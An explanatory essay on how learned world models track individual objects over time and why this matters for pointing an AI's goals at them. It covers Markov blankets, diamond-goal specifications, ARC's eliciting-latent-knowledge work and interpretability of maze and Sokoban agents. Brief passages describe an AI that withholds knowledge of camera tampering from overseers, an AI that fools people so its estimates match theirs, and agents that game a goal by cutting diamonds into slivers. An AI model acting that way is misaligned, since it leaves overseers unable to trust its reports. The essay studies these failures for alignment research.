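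### A cradle, a fuse, an attractor and a cell

The first system was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end sends a ball out at the other. An earlier method, which draws a fixed blanket based on forces, found one object centred on the middle ball, no matter which balls were moving. The new method usually labelled the swinging balls as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the surroundings. Balls joined the boundary only briefly, around a collision, so it was usually empty. In the second most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, a ball swinging on one side was the object, and a ball swinging on the other side was the surroundings.

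Both groupings match ways people see the toy, but neither follows a particular ball. In the more common solution, the object is a swinging motion that passes from one ball to another, like the M that passed between blocks A and B on the ring. The object label therefore gives little information about what happened to the leftmost ball.

The burning fuse matched the method's purpose more closely. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames that travelled along a line of fuel particles, some steadily and some in bursts, and recorded the fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 points and 800 moments. The method labelled the burning zone as the object and gave it a boundary with two roles, one for its front edge and one for its back. In one example, the flame went out about 120 time units into the simulation, and the object label disappeared with it. The model could use up to 12 large-scale numbers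 but needed only about six.

The inside variable $z$ mainly tracked how much heat the flame released and was hardly related to the flame's position, which the surroundings variable $s$ tracked best. This matches the block on the strip, whose position had to belong to its environment. Someone trying to locate the flame would therefore learn little from $z$, but could use $s$ or the labels, which show which points are burning.

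Some runs gave less sensible results, such as labelling the burnt part of the fuse as the object and the zone of heat release as its boundary. These runs scored lower, so they were discarded when only the best run was kept. The preference for simple explanations therefore agreed with human judgement in this case, but only after repeated attempts.

The other two systems show that the labels don't always identify a distinct object. The Lorenz attractor is a set of equations whose solution circles one centre for a while, then switches unpredictably to another. The only observed element was a single moving point, which the method labelled "object" near the left centre, "surroundings" near the right one, and "boundary" in between. These labels divide the point's history into phases, which may be useful, but they don't separate one part of the world from another.

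The last system was a simulated cell, in which a random soup of particles gathers into a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating arms. The researchers allowed for 11 objects, and the method found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. It therefore labelled the membrane as a different object once the arms grew. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept switching labels as the cell pulsated. The method distinguished the cell's parts and stages, but it did not give the membrane a single label for as long as it existed, which a pointer to the membrane would need.

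### How far this answers the flame objection

Critics of blankets have often used flames as a counterexample because the matter in a flame is constantly replaced. Friston has also denied that a candle flame has a blanket. Beck and Ramstead call this view a misconception that comes from tying blankets to fixed places or fixed matter, and they think their simulations settled the debate.

In the fuse example, one model followed 200 flames through a fixed medium, with a boundary that moved at different speeds in different histories. A list of places or particles could not have followed the flames this way. The example is a counterexample to the claim that no blanket method can follow something whose material changes.

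The fitted model assumes, through the zeros in its matrix, that the flame's inside and outside are independent given its boundary, and the paper reports no test of this assumption on the simulated fuse. Such independence would not distinguish the flame anyway, since the two ends of any stretch of fuse separate it from the rest, so the method relies on a preference for a simple model to single out the flame.

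The model also follows the flame only while it has data. To simplify the model, Beck and Ramstead assumed that the hidden variables change linearly and that label changes do not depend on those variables. They say that as a result the algorithm "cannot be relied upon for prediction". The model treats any non-linear behaviour as noise. Each point on the fuse also has its own chain of labels, so the model does not represent fire spreading to the next point. Once observations stop, the label probabilities drift towards the same values everywhere and the predicted flame dissolves, whereas a world model used for planning would need to keep the flame together.

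Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested the independence itself on a different system. Two chemicals react and diffuse across a surface, and one of them forms spots that drift slowly, grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson outlined each spot with an image-processing method and compared the average concentration in its core with the average in a ring just outside. The two averages shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the edge of the spot is a blanket, the shared information should fall to about zero once the state of the edge is known.

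When Pearson used the flow of chemicals across the edge as the boundary variable, the shared information rose by 73%, to 0.130 nats. Both sides affect the flow, so knowing it adds a dependence between them, as with the ball that either of two hands could have pushed. Using the concentration at the edge worked better, but removed only 19% of the shared information.

Pearson then used a band of the surrounding surface as the boundary and measured the information shared between the core and a ring beyond the band. For comparison, Pearson repeated this with disks of equal size that contained no spot. A spot has a radius of about 21 pixels.

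| Shared information (nats) | Flow only, no band | Band of 8 pixels | Band of 16 pixels | Band of 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Around empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The negative values are estimation noise. A band about as wide as the spot's radius works as a blanket, but a narrower band works just as well around a region with no spot. Independence at a distance is therefore a property of the chemical surface, and only the extra width of about 8 pixels is due to the spots.

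This does not test Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, because Pearson looked at single instants and summarised each region by simple averages, whereas their blankets apply to whole paths through time. The empty disks still support Beck and Ramstead's warning that a blanket alone doesn't identify a thing. The spots would also suit Wentworth's criterion, since they exchange material, move, change shape and resemble one another. Testing it would require following each spot through time, because the criterion compares what a boundary contains now with where those contents go later.

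If blankets are so common, the boundary a method finds depends heavily on its rule for choosing among them. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adds a designer's requirements to the rule in Beck and Ramstead's method. In one experiment, the data came from 30 points on the wall of a simulated double-walled cup, whose outside stayed at about 31 °C. The method usually put 3 of the points in the boundary when given the requirements for an espresso cup, but from the same data it put 21 there when given those for a travel mug. In another experiment, Possati gradually raised the desired outside temperature. The boundary stayed at 2 points up to 76 °C and then jumped to 11 at 80 °C.

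Possati presents these simulations as illustrations of a theory, not as evidence about real cups. They also don't allow the boundary to move, which is the feature that matters most for flames, because each point gets a single label based on its average over time. They do show that the inferred boundary can depend heavily on what the method's user wants from the object, especially when no division fits the data much better than the others.

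### When the structure itself has to be inferred

Thane Ruthenis, in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025), argues that moving objects are one case of a wider problem. A glider in the Game of Life always has five live cells and moves one cell diagonally every four steps. After 1,000 steps it is 250 cells away along the diagonal, so it isn't a function of any fixed group of cells near its starting point. Ruthenis tried defining it as a function of the entire grid but found this clumsy, because the function would need a custom rule for every possible arrangement.

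The same problem arises without any movement through space. When a person changes the television channel, the same light-sensitive cells in the eye carry information about a different part of the world. A newspaper's front page is connected to different events each day. A mind copied from neurons to a computer would keep its high-level behaviour while every lower-level variable changed. Methods that learn how variables are connected usually assume one fixed structure and many samples from it. But in these cases, Ruthenis writes, "the structure itself gets resampled", and a learner may see each structure only once.

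Ruthenis suggests treating the structure as another unknown, with a prior that favours simple worlds. Seeing a dog would then make it likely that the same dog will exist a moment later, that it has a heart and probably four legs, and that its owner is nearby. These guesses don't require knowing in advance which cells or pixels the dog will occupy.

A learner also needs a way to recognise a familiar thing in a new form. Many image networks have a limited version of this ability built in. They can recognise a dog that has moved to the left because they apply the same feature detectors at every position. Ruthenis wants an equivalent for other changes, such as the change from seeing an event to reading about it. The learner would try likely transformations of the data until something familiar appeared. The prior has to rule out most conceivable transformations, because there is always some rule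 that turns one piece of data into any other. Ruthenis leaves the mathematics open and asks whether anyone has studied structures that change in this way.

Beck and Ramstead's labels are a partial answer, since they can be used to infer what belongs to the object at each moment. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) offers another, a method for systems that switch between several causal structures, such as monitored computer networks. The method assigns each moment to a structure according to how well the variables in a Markov blanket predict what happens, and then recovers the causal graph for each structure. The experiments covered only linear relationships and two or three structures, and moments close to a switch were hard to assign.

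If each position of a glider counted as a new structure, a method of this kind would have too many structures to handle, because 1,000 steps would produce 250 positions with four shapes at each. A model would do better to learn one law for the glider and a separate variable for its position. One commenter on Ruthenis's post proposed something similar, comparing it to a computer program in which the result of one function determines which function to call next. The glider's position determines which cells to read, and those cells give its shape, just as the block's position on the strip determined which lamp mattered.

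The model still needs a way to find the position. Another commenter suggested starting with whatever stands out, for example by running the world for 1,000 steps and selecting every cell whose value changed. On an otherwise empty grid, this immediately finds the glider's trail, and the commenter expected that similar steps could handle a grid with many objects. The copied mind is harder to track because its neurons and its computer may share no location, material or visible shape, so a tracker would have to recognise it by how it works.

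## What different goals require a model to keep track of

A fixed boundary is enough for some goals. A system meant to keep a room empty can check the same few cells at every step, but one meant to guard a particular diamond has to track that diamond as it moves.

Diamonds are a common example in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. The goal avoids disputes about human values because diamond has a physical definition. *Ontology identification*, an article on the same problem, measures diamond by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

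A pointer to the diamond requires more than such a definition. It must pick out the diamond in whatever variables the model uses, both now and in the futures the model predicts, and keep working when the model learns something new.

### Four goals about diamonds

Suppose a region model records the mass of diamond $d_i(t)$ in each cell $i$ and whether the cell contains anything, $x_i(t)$. An entity model records each entity $k$'s position $p_k(t)$, mass $m_k(t)$, and a label $c_k(t)$ that is 1 for a diamond and 0 for anything else. Let $V$ be a vault, $R$ an empty room, and entity 1 the diamond in the vault.

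| Goal | Over tracked entities | Over fixed regions |
|---|---|---|
| This diamond stays in the vault (an individual) | $p_1(t) \in V$ at every step | No direct formula; needs a tracker |
| There are many diamonds (a kind) | $\sum_k c_k(t)$ is large | Many separate clumps of cells with $d_i(t) > 0$ |
| There is much diamond material (an amount) | $\sum_k c_k(t)\,m_k(t)$ is large | $\sum_i d_i(t)$ is large |
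| Nothing enters this room (a place) | $p_k(t) \notin R$ for every entity at every step | $x_i(t) = 0$ for every cell in $R$ at every step |

If a goal concerns a particular diamond and the model uses fixed regions, the designer has to add a tracker. Checking only whether the vault's cells contain a diamond would let any diamond satisfy the goal, just as block B on the ring could satisfy a goal meant for block A. If two diamonds pass through the same cell together, the tracker also needs their speeds or some other clue to determine which one comes out where.

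Counting diamonds over regions requires a rule for grouping cells, and a simple rule would count two touching diamonds as one. Finding the total mass of diamond requires no such rule. If a 1-gram diamond lies across two cells, with 0.7 grams in one and 0.3 in the other, the sum is still 1 gram. An entity model can add up masses just as easily if its variables include mass, but a slot trained to reconstruct pictures may not represent mass.

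The place goal suits regions best, because the entity formula covers only the entities in the model. The designer has to make sure there is an entity for everything that could enter, including smoke, water and a person who was out of view at the start. But an image patch stays at a fixed position in the picture, so if the camera turns, the patches that showed the room now show the corridor. The model then has to track the room itself.

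### Hard cases

Suppose the diamond weighs 2 grams and a slot model receives camera images of it. The table shows what happens to three of the goals and whether the model's predicted images are wrong.

| Event | "This diamond" | Number of diamonds | Amount of diamond | Wrong pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief leaves a perfect copy | May now refer to the copy | 1 | 2 g | No, after the exchange |
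| Someone cuts it into 1.2 g and 0.8 g | Unclear | 2 | 2 g | Not necessarily |
| Someone grinds it to dust | Unclear, perhaps gone | 0, or millions | Almost 2 g | Not necessarily |
| It goes into a drawer and comes back | May refer to something else | 1, if the model remembers it | 2 g, if the model remembers it | Only if the model forgets it |
| Its slot swaps with another diamond's | Refers to the other diamond | Unchanged | Unchanged | No |
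| It never had a slot | Refers to nothing | Too low | Too low | Perhaps slightly |

If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy, a particle simulator with permanently numbered particles still tracks the original as it leaves. A slot that relies on appearance may switch to the copy, and every later frame will then match the model's predictions. The place goal is useful here, because the copy had to enter the vault. A designer who can't track a diamond reliably might therefore guard it by making sure that nothing enters or leaves the vault, though this works only as long as nobody needs to take the diamond out.

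Cutting the diamond increases the number of diamonds but not the amount of diamond, so only an agent rewarded for the number would gain by cutting one stone into a thousand slivers. Grinding hardly affects the amount either, because even in a flawless cube of diamond one micrometre wide, only about 0.05% of the atoms are on the surface, where they have fewer than four carbon neighbours. As with the torn bread, tracking doesn't settle which piece, if any, is "this diamond", so the person who set the goal has to decide.

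The model can fail in two ways in the drawer example. If it loses the information that the drawer contains a diamond, it predicts an empty drawer, and the mistake shows when someone opens it. If it keeps that information but gives the diamond a new slot when it reappears, the picture is right, but a goal attached to the old slot now refers to something else, as happened with the kayaker.

Swapped slots show most clearly why accurate predictions are not enough. A slot decoder $D$ usually ignores the order of its slots, so

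$$D(s_1, s_2) = D(s_2, s_1).$$

When two slots swap entities, the predicted picture stays the same, so training on pictures alone does not prevent the swap. The swap does change a consistency loss like SlotContrast's. It can affect only the individual goal, which refers to a particular slot, because the formulas for the number, amount and place goals treat all entities alike.

A missing slot for a diamond may also go unnoticed. A small diamond adds little to the reconstruction error, and while it stays still, the slot for the shelf can describe it as part of the shelf. The omission becomes obvious only when someone picks the diamond up.

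More training on prediction can correct a model that forgets what is in the drawer, but it doesn't directly train the model to correct a swap or a goal that has moved to a copy. Someone who checks only the predicted pictures won't notice either of these two failures.

### The diamond on camera and the glider between two sensors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, has studied a related problem in which the camera is unreliable. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that look identical on camera. In one, a diamond is safe. In the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show it still there. No goal defined only over camera images can distinguish the two worlds. According to ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a model that predicts the images may still contain the information that someone tampered with the camera, and the problem is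 to make the model report it.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* reduces the problem to the Game of Life, a world of cells. Scientists who don't know its rules observe it through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is on, which happens on 0.1% of time steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this pattern on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing that it consists of five live cells.

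The scientists then train a predictor on the sensor readings. ARC supposes that the predictor fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells on, runs the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs what each sensor would report. The predictor reproduces the A–B pattern, so gliders must occur in its simulation, but all its variables describe fixed cells. When A and B fire in a new case, the scientists want to know whether a glider passed between them.

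ARC proposes to find why the pattern is common in the predictor's output, and then to check whether that reason applies to the new case. A crude argument treats the cells as independent at every step. The chance that a cell is on then falls from 10% to 5% to about 0.75%, and nothing links the two sensors. A better argument also accounts for gliders. The five cells of a glider appear by chance at about 0.004% of starting positions, the path ahead is probably clear, and a glider that passes A will then reach B 100 steps later. This argument predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, which is still too low but 40 times the rate for independent sensors. The glider detector checks that a glider appeared in the new run and that nothing got in its way.

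No cell in the predictor represents the glider, and the detector reads different cells depending on where the glider appears. The explanation thus points to a moving object inside a model made entirely of fixed regions.

The proposal has a problem when the pattern has several causes. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the link between A and B, and the rest comes from acorns, small patterns that grow and might set off both sensors. The scientists require an explanation to cover at least 99.9% of the link. For each new case, they search for an explanation that meets this standard without covering that case. If they find one, they flag the case as possibly not a glider. An explanation that leaves out acorns still covers 99.99% of the link, so the method flags every acorn.

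It also flags real gliders with an unusual origin, such as those emitted by a glider gun, because the explanation from the training data has gliders forming by chance at the start. ARC suggests pointing to the latest common cause of both signals. An explanation would also have to account for A firing and for B firing in the new case, so it would presumably have to include a glider passing A and meeting no debris, wherever that glider came from. ARC isn't sure this will work, partly because a correlation is defined over many cases, and it is unclear what it means for a single one.

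Another difficulty is that the method could flag everything. A new case may include an irrelevant event that occurs in only one of every 10,000 training cases, such as a certain distant cell being on. An explanation that assumes this event doesn't happen still covers about 99.99% of the link but excludes the new case. ARC hopes to rule out explanations that add an assumption they never use, but it has no finished method for doing so.

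### When the normal reason is too strict

If the proposal worked, it would test identity over time. One glider passing A and a different one passing B would not count as a glider travelling between them. Neither would a glider that hits debris after passing A, even if a new glider immediately formed nearby and continued to B.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the same idea to a robber who violently disturbs the diamond in a way engineered to leave its atoms arranged as before. The test is whether the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason. ARC similarly counts a strawberry that a robot picks from a field, but not an atom-by-atom replica. A strawberry that was smashed and perfectly rebuilt probably doesn't count either, although that depends on how people define a strawberry. ARC compares this to a person who asks an AI to move them somewhere and would not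 accept being killed and replaced by a copy.

That comparison is persuasive for individuals but much less so for kinds and amounts. A synthetic diamond has the same carbon bonds as a mined one, but it comes from a factory. If all the training examples came from mines, a test of the normal reason would presumably reject synthetic diamonds, and an agent asked to make diamonds could not count the ones it made. The scientists could add synthetic diamonds to the examples, but they would have to know in advance which origins should count.

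### Wentworth's pointers problem

ARC's scientists at least start from a pattern in their own observations. Wentworth describes a more general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly care about latent variables, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, which they infer instead of observing directly. They care about the true values of these variables. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy isn't satisfied if the stranger only looks happy.

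These variables belong to a person's model of the world, and an AI's model may have nothing that corresponds to them. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model may predict badly, while one that uses a better model may have no way to represent what the person cares about. Wentworth thinks some concepts avoid this problem. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different model could learn to recognise it too.

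Even a goal as simple as making diamonds can become unclear when the agent's model of the world changes. *Ontology identification* describes an agent that can represent only worlds made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal atomic nuclei, the simplest explanation it can represent is that it lives inside a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer. A sensible agent would instead redefine carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons, but the article gives no general rule for such changes. The agent would also have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts.

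A much smaller update could break a pointer in a slot model. For instance, further training might merge the separate slots for a ring and its diamond into one. The article suggests writing a program that recognises diamonds from their structure in the model and running it again after every change. This could restore a goal about diamonds as a kind or about the amount of diamond. For a goal about one particular diamond, the program would also need a record of which one it was.

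*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) gives the example of depression, which people often talk about as a single hidden condition, but which many psychologists think is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI with the more detailed model might have no variable for depression at all. Translating between the two models might help, but Demski notes that there may be no good translation. Demski would instead have people judge whether the AI's estimates follow the truth, much as a patient may trust a psychiatrist's judgement of their depression more than their own. Agreement with people's own estimates can't be the target, because an AI could achieve it by fooling them.

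By this standard, a patch model with no variable for the diamond would be acceptable if people had good reason to trust its reports about that diamond. The test should include cases in which someone swaps the diamond for a copy, since ordinary cases wouldn't show whether the model was tracking the original.

### Inferring a goal from what a person does

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes a way to infer the goals of one person, called the operator, from an AI's world model. Engineers would first train the model only to predict observations. One program would then find the operator in the model and estimate the operator's policy $\pi$, the rule by which the operator chooses actions. A second program would infer a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each sequence of the model's internal states. Finally, the AI would search for actions that score highly on $U$.

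To infer $U$, the proposal favours goals that are simple and that the operator pursues well. With $\pi'$ as a randomly chosen policy and $K(U)$ as the length in bits of the shortest program for $U$, the idea is

$$g = -\log_2 \Pr\big[\,\mathbb E\,U(\pi') \ge \mathbb E\,U(\pi)\,\big], \qquad P(U) \propto 2^{-K(U)} \cdot 2^{\,g}.$$

The number $g$ measures the operator's competence, since it is high when few random policies would do as well. Suppose the operator guards a diamond but sometimes forgets to lock the vault. The goal "keep the diamond in the vault" takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the operator, so $g = 10$. A goal with an exception for every forgotten night takes 35 bits and fits the behaviour better, with $g = 12$. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-23}$. The simple goal is therefore about 8,000 times as likely, so the method correctly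 treats the forgotten nights as mistakes.

The competence term also helps with Stuart Armstrong's objection that simplicity alone can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If the operator's goal were to lose the diamond, almost every random policy would do better than the operator's, and $g$ would be close to zero.

But the length of $U$ depends on the model's variables. "This diamond stays in the vault" is short if the model has a variable for the diamond. If the variables describe only patches, $U$ also needs a tracker to follow the diamond between them. If the tracker adds 15 bits, the goal starts out about 33,000 times less likely than "some diamond stays in the vault". The operator's ordinary behaviour fits both goals equally well if nobody has ever exchanged the diamond. The method could still find the right goal, because it also considers what the operator would do in hypothetical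 situations, such as chase a thief who had left a copy. This requires the model to represent the original and the copy as different things. The proposal describes the more general worry that unfamiliar variables and a preference for simplicity could together produce strange goals.

The researchers tested the method only on a very small example, and they say it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations a neural network represents. Finding the operator is also difficult, since chess programs, thermometers and evolution might all look like more competent agents with simpler goals than the operator. All three researchers ended the project more worried that parts of the system would develop goals of their own. Their proposal also doesn't solve Wentworth's problem, because it defines the operator's goal over the AI's internal states and so assumes that those states already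 contain what the operator cares about.

### Several candidates for the same concept

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) is more optimistic, arguing that if people could read an AI's world model completely, they could direct the AI at almost any target. The argument relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same useful concepts. But the essay grants that people may be too inconsistent for "human values" to refer to anything definite, and lists other possible targets, such as carrying out instructions as the speaker meant them.

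In *Take 4* (2022), Charlie Steiner objects that a model may contain too many suitable concepts. People describe one another in many ways, and several of these descriptions include something called "human values". If one of these concepts is natural enough for an AI to learn, most of the others probably are too, and there may be no sharp boundaries between them. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some concepts are more natural than others, and that an AI would mainly use the most natural ones, perhaps a minimal concept that captures what the rest have in common. A commenter asked what anyone could do with this minimal concept. The reply was that it would be safe to optimise, but the post doesn't show this, and the concept that best predicts people's behaviour may not be the one they would want an AI to pursue.

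A goal of making diamonds also depends on how the model represents them. It might represent them as carbon crystals, as cut gems or as things that sparkle. All three concepts fit a stone in a jeweller's window, but only the first fits diamond dust and only the last fits cut glass. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a way to train an agent without choosing a definition. The agent is rewarded for approaching diamonds, so that its motivation attaches to whatever concept of diamond it has already learned. The essay predicts that the agent will seek typical diamonds. It aims for an agent that makes many diamonds, not as many as possible. This restriction is sensible because an agent that searches for the most extreme outcome is more likely to reach cases that fit some of the candidate concepts but not others.

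Most of this debate concerns categories rather than individuals. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) calls for research on natural abstractions to distinguish more clearly between categories, such as balls, and individuals, such as one ball called Bluey. A concept of balls is useful because a learner can apply what it learns from one ball to the next. Knowing which ball is Bluey helps with prediction only if Bluey's history affects what happens later. Steiner adds in *Take 5* that there is little pressure on a neural network to learn a second solution to a problem once it has one that works. If two diamonds look and behave alike, a network trained only to predict may therefore never learn to tell them apart, even though their owner cares which one is in the vault.

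## Finding goal-relevant objects inside trained networks

If a goal concerns one particular diamond, researchers have to find the part of the trained network that represents that diamond. They rely on two basic tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a fact from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. An intervention changes some of those activations to test whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

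A linear probe learns a vector of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and picks the answer with the highest score $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the list of activations. The same vector can serve for an intervention. Changing the activations to

$$g' = g + \alpha\,w_k$$

raises the score of answer $k$ by an amount that depends on the strength $\alpha$. If the network uses this information, it should now act as though $k$ were true.

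A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself, even if the network does not represent it. On the ring of eight cells, a probe could learn to report the block's position by checking which cell is full, although no cell variable follows the block. Researchers therefore often train a second probe on the network's raw input and measure how much more accurate the probe trained on the activations is.

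An intervention can show that a network uses the information in an activation, but it may not reveal whether the activation represents a particular object or only an occupied place. If an edit at cell 5 draws an agent there, the edited activation could mean "block A is here" or just "a block is here". To find out, an experimenter could edit the activations for block A, let A trade places with an identical block B, and see whether the effect moves with A or stays at the cell.

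### Cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for it and sometimes for the corner. In mazes where the network had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

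About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers looked at these channels with the cheese in different places and found 11 that had high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, along with a little other information.

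Changing just one of the 32,768 activations often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this control by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead straight to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a stray move about 1% and 3% of the time, respectively, although it might still reach the square after straying.

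Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other cheese-related circuits that the researchers didn't find. They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner worked, but subtracting it did not.

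In the test with two identical objects, swapping two identical pieces of cheese would leave every activation in this network unchanged, because the activations depend only on the current picture of the maze. The 11 channels represent places that contain cheese, so they could support a goal about cheese in general but not one about a particular piece.

### Plans on a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent has to push boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a separate world model. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and carries them from one move to the next. This gives the network a memory, which it would need to track one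 of several identical boxes.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if that won't happen. In one comparison, a probe on the third layer scored about 0.8 for each direction, where 1 is perfect, while a probe on the raw board scored 0.23 for one direction and 0 for the other three. When the researchers drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had to wait before its first move, which is consistent with the agent using that time to plan.

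For the interventions, they built levels with a short route and a long route. They added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
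|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Redirecting a box was harder, and at the first layer it failed in almost half of cases. The edits also succeeded less often when Bush and colleagues made them too strong or left out the "never" vectors. In another set of levels, the agent normally blocks a corridor with its first push and can't finish. Editing the box's planned direction at the second layer helped no more than adding a random vector, although editing the agent's planned route at the same layer often worked.

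In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan of a similar network without probes. They inspected its 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 as path channels. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%.

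Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next move by editing the channels directly. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for vectors from a probe. Editing the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probe vectors. They explain that the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The agent channels scored lower than the box channels because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The higher figures in the table above come from a different test, which measures a choice between two routes in specially built levels.

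Some of the network's weights form the plan by extending paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles send negative values back along paths that fail. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 allowed a network trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 board. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk at the 2026 ICLR conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

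But the plan applies to squares rather than to particular boxes. An arrow applies to whichever box is on its square when the move is due. If two boxes are due to leave the same square in different directions, some channels store the later move until the earlier one is complete, so the network distinguishes the moves by their order. A person can follow the arrows to work out which box is going to which target, but none of the labelled channels is dedicated to a particular box. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels, and one of these might be.

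Ordinary Sokoban gives the network little reason to tell the boxes apart, because any box can go on any target. A better test would be a modified game in which one box carries a mark in the opening frame only, and the agent earns its reward only if that box reaches a target. If researchers found the activations that record the mark, they could edit them so that a different box counted as the marked one, then let the agent push both boxes around. If the edit still picked out the same box after it had moved, the network would be tracking a box rather than a fixed region.

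### Reflexes without long-range plans

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to redirect an agent whose internal layout does not match a board. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Probes on its activations predicted its likely goals accurately, but so did probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible task obvious. Adding vectors from the activation probes to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

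The researchers had more success changing the network's weights. They trained the agent further with a new reward, such as one for killing cows, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained one on the new task. They conclude that the agent has reflexes that can be partly redirected, such as a tendency to gather coal under certain conditions, but no long-range planning that could be aimed at a new goal.

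This is weaker evidence of a goal representation than the maze edits, because the copied weights came from training on the new goal. The researchers don't know how to use the method for a goal the agent never learned. Because the agent was rewarded for killing any cow, the experiment also can't show whether it keeps track of a particular one. The agent receives its recent observations, so one could test this by rewarding it only for killing the first cow it met in a field with two identical cows.

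### Image patches that belong together

Large vision transformers have no slots for objects, but their activations may still record which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with a probe that takes the activation vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches and computes

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\big((W_1 x)\cdot(W_2 y) + b\big).$$

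The learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ turn each patch's activations into a much shorter "binding vector", $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in SPARTAN's gates. On DINOv2-Large, the probe classified 90.2% of pairs correctly. Always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6%, so the probe made about 64% fewer errors than that rule.

The best probe accuracy was 84.2% for a network trained on labelled images, 82.9% for CLIP, which is trained on captioned images, and 76.3% for MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images. All of these networks use patches, so the difference must come mainly from their training. In a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the identical cars, but later layers grouped all the red cars together, so someone looking for a particular car could miss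 it by reading only the final layer.

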